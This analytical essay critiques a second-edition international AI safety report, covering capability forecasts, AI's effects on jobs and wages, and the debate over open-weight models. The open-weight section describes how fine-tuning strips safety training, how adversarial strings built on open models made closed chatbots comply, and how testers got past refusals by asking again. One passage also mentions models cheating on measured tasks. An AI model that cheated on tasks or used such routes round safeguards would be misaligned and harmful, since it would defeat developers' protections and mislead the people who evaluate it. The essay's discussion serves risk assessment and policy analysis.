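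But a finance ministry can't prepare equally for a plateau in AI progress and for AI that outperforms its staff. It has to weight the scenarios, and if the experts don't supply weights, it will use its own, which are likely to be worse.

### Where the 20%, 8% and 18% come from

Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities for one question, whether AI will dramatically speed up AI research. They report that AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. They add that "forecasters' estimates" increased to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

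The last figure is puzzling as written, because 18% is lower than the experts' initial 20%. In the original study, the 18% is the superforecasters' median alone, and the experts' forecast hardly changed, from 20% to 20.5%. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the study as a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and superforecasters. If AI did outperform people at month-long research, the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, would nearly agree with the experts. METR concluded that this single observation would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. The report's wording obscures this finding, which is very useful because it identifies evidence that would bring the two sides together.

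The sample consisted of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The writers call the study a pilot but don't give these numbers. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR warned that the group did not represent AI specialists in general and that some of the statistics were fragile. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so one expert changing their answer could shift it noticeably.

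The question itself was demanding. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor as it did between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Because these gains multiply, tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor *g*:

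(g_fast)² = (g_usual)⁶, so g_fast = (g_usual)³

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, as in the report's figures, effective compute grows 15-fold in a normal year and would have to grow 3,375-fold in an accelerated one. Doubling the pace would be extraordinary but would still count as a "no". The last two-year period that qualifies begins in January 2027.

METR also asked both groups about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Bengio and colleagues don't mention these forecasts. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the groups differed by a factor of more than 30, compared with a factor of two or three on the pace of progress. The gap on extreme events remained when METR told both groups to assume a threefold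 or even a tenfold acceleration.

The writers cite the RE-Bench test as empirical evidence on automated research. AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks on this test but did worse than people at eight-hour ones. Both groups in METR's study agreed that they would learn little about acceleration even from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

Medians also don't show how much individual forecasts differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the writers use for their mathematics forecast. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The phrase "experts disagree" may therefore lead readers to think that individual experts are more confident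 than they are.

### The software forecast against the record

The report's most concrete forecast is about software. In 2025, AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a professional 30 minutes, and the length of tasks they could complete this reliably had been doubling every seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the trend continued, agents could complete hours-long projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade.

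Progress has been much faster than that. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

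METR's headline figures usually refer to a 50% success rate, while the report's forecast assumed 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but Hobbs and colleagues report only 26 minutes at 80%. If the ratio is still roughly the same, a 40-hour time horizon at 50% corresponds to seven or eight hours at 80%. On that estimate, agents have reached the hours-long milestone early but have not quite reached the days-long one. At the current pace, they would reach the second during 2027, about three years ahead of the forecast.

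Even people who followed the trend closely guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the length of tasks AI models can complete with 50% success would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, after METR had estimated one new model's task length at around 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

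The working week is still a rough figure, partly because measurements of long tasks depend heavily on estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Results also depend on how cheating by the models is scored. In June, METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at over 270 hours if it counted as success.

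Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the report's extrapolation, because part of the seven-month trend covers the easier range. It hardly weakens the case that progress since then has been fast, because the recent gains all come from the harder range.

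Another test supports the same conclusion. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an April 2026 Epoch AI report in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch AI believed the job would take a human engineer weeks. This kind of job suits AI, however, because the original program shows what the right output looks like.

### The mathematics forecast

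The other dated forecast concerns FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of them by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-5 solved about 25% in 2025. The main text calls the problems "undergraduate-level", but the technical supplement says that about half require graduate-level knowledge and another quarter or so would take top mathematicians hours or days. Someone who read only the main text would think the experts expected much less of AI than they did.

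The best evidence on this forecast is indirect and involves another prediction by the same panel. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. One proof doesn't show how well a system would score on a benchmark, since people can put an enormous amount of computing into a single problem. Still, it would be surprising if systems that can contribute to such a proof had trouble with half of FrontierMath, and both percentages now look too low.

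### Scenarios that have lost support

The stalling scenario has fared worst. It assumes a plateau at tasks of about four hours, but by January 2026, before the report came out, Claude Opus 4.5 could already do software tasks of about five hours half the time, as Cotra noted.

The slowing scenario also looks unlikely to hold, at least for software. It projects 48 hours of work by mid-2030, and the best agents are already at about 40. They are even ahead of the two faster scenarios. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 gives about ten hours by November 2026, and the accelerating curve adds only a few hours to that.

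This doesn't show that progress is following the accelerating scenario, because the scenarios cover nine kinds of capability, including creativity, social interaction and robotics, and AI has done unusually well in software. In the OECD data, for example, the length of drive a Tesla could manage without human intervention doubled only every 20 months. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants with uneven progress, such as "digital-only AI", which is highly capable on a computer but very limited in the physical world.

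They also point out that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop. Progress over the past year has ruled out a plateau at the 2025 level in software and mathematics, but a plateau at a higher level is still possible.

### What is still in dispute

It is still unclear how well these skills carry over to work without checkable answers. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the report's writing group, said he was not surprised. These results support the people who doubt that reasoning will transfer, although two tasks are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

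Experts also still disagree about automated research. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That would be a large effect, but smaller than the threefold acceleration in the pilot survey, and it concerns only one company.

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own progress. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one above-trend model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of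 the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts could be true. Hobbs and colleagues mention that new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. If so, AI might be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on trend, because progress would have slowed without it. An index of actual progress can't distinguish this from a world in which AI makes little difference, because it doesn't measure how fast the lab would have moved without AI.

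Forecasts for the longer term have not converged on rapid change either. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, based on a poll from April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress.

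The milestone is extremely strict, since a single occupation in which AI lags would be enough to delay it. This may help explain why the dates seem inconsistent with a task length that doubles every few months. The respondents also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and software. Someone could reasonably say 2050 and still think the accelerating scenario likely, because that scenario only requires AI to match people in most cognitive work, while the milestone requires it to beat the top tenth of every profession.

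## Jobs and wages: a dispute whose cause is explained

In section 2.3.1 of the second edition, on the labour market, Bengio and colleagues write, "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". In the summary box, they explain that some economists predict modest macroeconomic effects and little change in total employment, while others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. They attribute the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cost-effectively than people, and about whether new kinds of work will appear.

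The assumptions behind each view are the most useful part of the passage, and a sentence that only described the two camps would have left them out. An official who doubts that AI will ever do nursing or plumbing cheaply can use them to work out which camp she belongs to and what evidence should change her mind.

The writers also specify that the disagreement is among economists, which narrows the dispute. One of the most alarming forecasts came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who is not an economist. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) begins with that forecast as one end of the debate, but section 2.3.1 of the report does not mention it.

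The two views in the box don't strictly contradict each other, because the second depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything. An economist could agree that wages would collapse in that case but still expect modest effects because she thinks it will never happen. The box also gives no dates, so both camps could be right, the first about the 2020s and the second about the 2040s.

### How a productivity gain can create or destroy jobs

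The case for modest effects starts from the fact that a tool can save labour without reducing employment. Suppose 100 translators each produce 10 documents a day, and AI raises their output by 25%. (Reported gains in most workplace experiments are 15–30%.) Each document then takes 20% less labour. Suppose its price also falls by 20%. If customers still want 1,000 documents a day, the employer needs only 80 translators. If the lower price leads customers to order 1,250, all 100 keep their jobs, and if they order 1,500, the employer needs 120.

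More generally, if output per worker rises by a factor *a* and prices fall in proportion, employment is multiplied by *a*^(ε−1), where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Even when translators lose out, their customers have money left over to spend on other things, and the displaced workers can move to jobs where demand is growing, some of which will be new. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, used similar reasoning to explain why two centuries of automation had not wiped out most work. Machines replace some labour, but they also make the remaining labour more valuable and raise output, which increases the demand for workers. He thought journalists and even experts tended to overlook this second effect.

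Bengio and colleagues add that past adjustments caused serious hardship for displaced workers, although wages rose strongly for many in the longer term. So "modest" in the box refers to the whole economy, and some people could still fare very badly.

In Autor's account, computers took over routine tasks that people could write down as rules, which Autor expected to make human problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. The obvious weakness in this historical argument is that general-purpose AI may also acquire those abilities. The translators in the example benefit from higher demand only because each document still needs a translator. If AI does the whole job, higher demand no longer helps translators.

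### How wages could collapse

The other camp asks what happens if machines can replace any kind of labour. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue that technology may first reduce the demand for labour, as it already has for some less-educated American workers. Machines may then become perfect substitutes for labour, meaning that enough extra machines could replace any amount of human work without reducing output.

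That alone would not make people redundant, because the machines might be too expensive. But the cost of a machine that can do a job limits the wage for that job. If software can do a bookkeeper's work for $50 a day, no employer in a competitive market will pay a bookkeeper more than that. As machines get cheaper, the limit falls, and workers move to jobs that are harder to automate, until no such jobs are left. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once the machines cost less than a person needs to survive.

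People often object, correctly, that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. But this only guarantees that some human work will be worth paying for, not that anyone can live on the wage.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turned similar ideas into a model. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Automation moves steadily up the ranking. Wages depend on whether automation, which makes labour less scarce, outpaces investment in capital, which makes labour scarcer. They simulate four cases.

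| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

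The size of the collapse follows from their equations. With their parameter values, and with *Φ* for the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* for the amount of capital per worker, the wage is

w = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

until it reaches a floor of 0.5, where an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. The simulations start with Φ = 0.608 and K = 4.6, which gives a wage of about 1.40. Falling to the floor is therefore a cut of 64%.

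If capital stayed at its initial level, the wage would hit the floor once machines could do about 82% of tasks. Nearly a fifth of tasks would still need people, but too many people would be competing for them. In practice, investment would add capital and delay the fall, perhaps indefinitely. Still, if automation outpaces investment, wages in the model can collapse before AI outperforms people at *nearly all* tasks, the condition given in the summary box. This is why disagreement about the speed of AI progress matters so much here.

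Korinek and Suh's model also bears on the second assumption in the box, the creation of new work. They argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for instance, involves drafting, reading and evaluating text, all of which people did long before. If machines can do every component, they can probably do the new job too. On this view the two assumptions are closely connected, and a new kind of work protects wages only if it includes something that machines can't do or that society reserves for people. They give priests and judges as possible examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

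These results depend heavily on assumptions nobody can check yet, especially about how many very hard tasks there are. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always remain for people. A model like this helps identify which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but it provides no evidence about which assumptions are true.

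### The weight each camp gets

The body of the section mostly cites two economists, Autor and Korinek, for the two sides. It supports the historical view with Autor's 2015 article and a later study of new occupations that he co-wrote. For the view that wages could collapse, it cites the two Korinek papers and Daniel Susskind's book *A World without Work*. It also cites Korinek and Suh for the opposite point, that effects will be more muted if AI stays narrow and people adopt it slowly. This is fair because the paper's model produces both results, but a citation to the paper therefore doesn't show which side Korinek and Suh take.

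The prediction of "modest macroeconomic effects" appears only in the summary box, which has no references. The obvious source would be Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and one of the report's senior advisers. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, he predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) over ten years, or about 0.7% in total. The writers cite at least five works that Acemoglu co-wrote on how automation affects labour in general, but they don't report this estimate, so readers can't see how small an effect "modest" means or that the best-known forecast of this kind covers only a decade.

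In other respects the historical view gets more weight. The writers cautiously state its conclusion in their own voice, saying that even if AI advances significantly, "there may still be plentiful employment opportunities", but they attribute the alternative to "other economists". Their advice to policymakers is about helping workers through disruption without stalling productivity growth, and it also mostly assumes that people will continue to live on wages.

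Korinek and Juelfs spend much of their paper on how people would get an income if work no longer paid enough to live on, and in that case they favour an unconditional basic income. The section leaves this option out, though the report's writers could have described it without breaking the ban on policy recommendations. By contrast, the concerned camp's reasoning shaped the section on loss of control.

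### The studies that find no overall effect

On present effects, Bengio and colleagues report that studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. For Denmark, they cite the wrong paper (reference 760), *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024). Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 people in 11 occupations to find out who used ChatGPT. They found, for example, that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, but they did not estimate its effect on employment.

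The writers almost certainly meant a later paper by the same economists, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The economists linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time.

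The claim holds with a different reference, but its wording is still too broad. The March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects above 2%, a slightly weaker result, and its data end in December 2024. More importantly, it compares adopters with non-adopters, so it can't detect a change that affects both equally, as an industry-wide fall in hiring caused by AI could. The paper is strong evidence of how early chatbots affected the people and workplaces that used them, but much weaker evidence about aggregate employment.

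Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the main American study, comes closer to an aggregate measure. It tracked the mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in "exposed" occupations, where AI could save time on many tasks, stayed steady, but it should have fallen if AI were destroying jobs on a large scale. Exposure also did not rise among the unemployed.

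In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers said their method might miss a small disruption to jobs but would detect a large one. They considered their findings consistent with harm to early-career workers. A later Yale update also found only a modest effect on employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

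### The studies that find fewer jobs for the young

The best-known evidence of harm comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not decline.

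The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, puts it at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so the ratio between the two fell by 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, not from job losses in the more exposed ones. Employers adjusted mostly by hiring less, and base pay has changed little.

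Bharat Chandar's other work shows that the two sets of findings are compatible. The Safety Report cites one of his papers among the studies that found no overall effect. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), he found no systematic differences in that paper between more and less exposed occupations in a national survey. Young people are a small part of the workforce, so their employment can fall noticeably without changing total employment much.

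The cause of the decline is harder to establish. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their results as patterns, not causal estimates. Some evidence points to AI as a cause, since the gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and their payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

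The most serious challenge to the AI explanation comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations there, but firms that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely to experience it than firms that did not. If AI tools were replacing junior staff, one would expect the fall to be more likely at firms that encouraged their use. Employers might hire less because they expect AI to do the work, which could affect adopters and non-adopters alike, but the study doesn't test this.

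Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, whom the writers also cite, did find a decline in junior employment using American résumés and job adverts. They used adverts asking for generative AI skills to identify firms that had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of chatbots, which people can pick up without specialist skills. For Britain, the writers cite Bouke Klein Teeselink's finding that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. His study again measures exposure, which is what AI could do at a firm, rather than whether anyone there uses it.

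### Why these studies can't settle the long-run dispute

The long-run dispute is about AI that can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and none of these studies examined such a system. Stable employment today fits the historical camp's view, but it also fits the early years of Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, when wages rise slightly. The fall in young people's employment could likewise be an ordinary period of adjustment or the first stage of something much larger. Economist Jed Kolko, who reviewed the research at an event the Hamilton Project describes, called it inconclusive even about the present and thought it gave only weak signals about the future.

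Evidence that directly tests the assumptions dividing the camps would be more informative. Humlum and Vestergaard provide some evidence about new work. At workplaces without any AI initiative, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, compared with about 17% where employers had active initiatives. The tasks included checking AI output and writing policies for its use. This favours the historical camp a little, though better AI might also do the checking.

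In Korinek and Suh's model, the clearest warning sign would be wages falling during an economic boom, which would look quite different from an ordinary recession or a weak market for graduates. In their AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages are far below their starting level.

### Layoffs and the economists' letter

Counts of the layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor substitute for such evidence, because they could be too high or too low. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) calls "AI-washing". Layoff counts also omit people whom companies never hire. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. SIEPR puts unemployment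 among recent American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. That figure is consistent with the payroll evidence, but it includes graduates in every field and can't isolate the effect of AI.

Economists have become more willing to treat large effects as a serious possibility. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released an open letter organised by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and two others. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The letter lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities.

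Acemoglu also signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's letter *We Must Act Now* (2026). In it, he called for redirecting AI to benefit workers, while Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, warned that waiting for certainty would mean arriving too late. Acemoglu could sign without giving up his low forecast because the letter's key verbs are "may" and "could". Its signatories agreed that governments should prepare for a transformation, without agreeing on how likely one is. The report's sentence about two camps leaves out this agreement because it groups economists only by the size of the effect they predict.

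## Open-weight models: a public dispute written as a trade-off

People argue about open-weight models at least as openly as economists argue about jobs. Yet in section 3.4 of the second edition, which covers these models, Bengio and colleagues never divide experts into camps or say that they disagree. They list benefits, then risks, and put unresolved questions under the headings "Evidence gaps" and "Challenges for policymakers". A reader who searches the text for "some experts" to find disputed topics will therefore miss this one.

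The dispute is easy to find outside the report. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. His company had used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach, and he argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the fight for open models to the earlier fight to keep one company from controlling access to the web. Hugging Face and the Mozilla Foundation both reviewed a draft of the safety report's second edition, so its writers almost certainly knew about the argument.

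### What both sides accept

The section's main unhedged statements describe two drawbacks of open weights, that release is irreversible and that users can remove safeguards. Both are accepted in the leading papers on each side. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, are broadly sympathetic to openness, but they call release irreversible and note that users can train away a model's safety behaviour. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue against releasing some future models and point out that anyone could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

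Bengio and colleagues cite twelve sources in their passage on benefits and thirteen in their passages on risks, but the kinds of evidence differ. At least six of the sources on risks are technical papers about how fine-tuning (further training on new examples) weakens safeguards. The title of one describes removing the safety training of Meta's Llama 3 "in minutes". The sources on benefits are mostly policy papers, with a few concrete cases such as a language model for Irish.

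The risk that safeguards will be removed therefore has better experimental support than any of the benefits. But removing a safeguard in a laboratory is very different from using the altered model to cause harm, and the section gives no estimate of how much extra harm open models have caused or how large their benefits are. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the economic benefits are largely undocumented.

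One of the six technical papers is about GPT-4, a closed model whose safeguards were vulnerable because outsiders could fine-tune it through the developer's own service. So the advantage of closed models depends on how much access their developers sell and how well they monitor it.

### The two cases

Kapoor and colleagues think the debate has gone wrong because people rarely ask what they are comparing open models with. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so may the internet. They therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. To show that it is high, a researcher would have to

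1. describe the threat and who would carry it out;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models make things worse;
5. consider how easily new defences could respond; and
6. state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be right.

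In their own preliminary analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because such tools already existed and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, because open models let people with no special skill make images of specific individuals, some of the models run on a phone, and good defences are hard to find.

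Seger and colleagues base their argument on what a model can do, whether or not it is the most advanced one available. They argue that open-sourcing software often makes it safer, because outsiders find flaws and developers fix them. They expect this to work less well for highly capable AI, because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix. Developers also can't make users install a fix, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has every reason not to install it.

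Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Seger and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks arise. They proposed withholding only some future models, "at least initially", and suggested alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

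The two papers are closer than the public argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues find the evidence of added risk insufficient in most cases, while Seger and colleagues warn about models that did not yet exist. They differ mainly on which side must prove its case. The first group wants sufficient justification before governments impose heavy burdens on open developers, and the second thinks it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous. For capabilities that could kill large numbers of people, Seger and colleagues' position seems stronger, because a mistaken delay can usually be undone but a mistaken release can't. That argument is much weaker for ordinary scams, where a bad outcome is recoverable and the comparison with existing tools matters more.

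Some of the evidence has also changed since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software vulnerabilities assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This casts doubt on the assumption, but the summary doesn't compare that cost with the cost of using a closed model or a skilled person, so the result doesn't measure marginal risk.

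People from both sides helped write the second edition. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in its writing group, as were Elizabeth Seger and her co-author Richard Moulange. Another of Seger's co-authors, Ben Bucknall, was a chapter lead. Seger is also the lead author of three of the twelve sources on benefits, so a sentence dividing experts into two camps would have described her poorly. The edition may list benefits and risks because everyone could accept that form, although nothing in it confirms this.

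### Whether safeguards can survive release

Under "Evidence gaps", Bengio and colleagues treat the effectiveness of tamper-resistant safeguards as an open empirical question. Developers can train a model to resist harmful modification, or filter dangerous material out of its training data so that attackers have less to recover. They report that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also report that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples.

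In the most prominent real-world example, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models as an attacker might, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is reassuring about those models, which were not very dangerous even after tampering, but it doesn't show that tampering was difficult. A more capable model might not pass the same test.

More recent results support the pessimists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open models on hacking tasks and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that their safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. These models may not have used the best available techniques, so the research question is still open, but a policymaker should not assume that a new open model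 has effective safeguards.

### How small risks add up

Marginal risk is the section's other large empirical question. The 2025 edition reported a high-level consensus that people should assess the risks of openness by marginal risk. The second edition calls this "one approach" and adds that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk.

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and regulators accept any release that raises it by no more than 5% relative to the models already available. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is

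R = 1% × 1.05ⁿ

After 20 releases it is about 2.7%, and after 40 it is about 7%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made only a small difference.

The problem comes from the moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, apparently a version of a paper that Bengio and colleagues cite on this point, contrasts it with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the total increase reaches 165% by the twentieth release, which is much harder to overlook. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases only against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

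Companies have an incentive to weaken their protections. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, some safety frameworks now allow a company to do so if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protections. GovAI still considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general.

Defenders of openness can reasonably reply that the example assumes every release adds risk and nobody responds. Many releases only match a model that people can already download. If 15 of the 20 add nothing, the risk rises to only 1.3%. Defences also improve, and the fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework requires analysts to consider this. If all 20 releases raise the risk by 5% each, but better defences cut it by 4% after each one, it ends at about 1.2%. The framework also doesn't require a moving baseline, since Kapoor and colleagues explicitly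 allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

The reply shows that accumulation isn't inevitable, but it relies on defenders keeping up. If those 20 releases came within a year, hospitals and other slow-moving institutions would have about two and a half weeks to adapt to each. Which side is right therefore depends partly on measurements, most of which are missing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle the matter, because people may later fine-tune the model into something more dangerous.

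### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers do measure how long open models take to match closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at "less than one year" in the text and "approximately one year" in a chart caption, where they cite Epoch AI's index of general capability. Both figures were cautious even then, because Epoch AI had used the same index in October 2025 to estimate an average lag of three months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months.

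Later estimates come from Epoch AI and AISI, from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Estimate | Published | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
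| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

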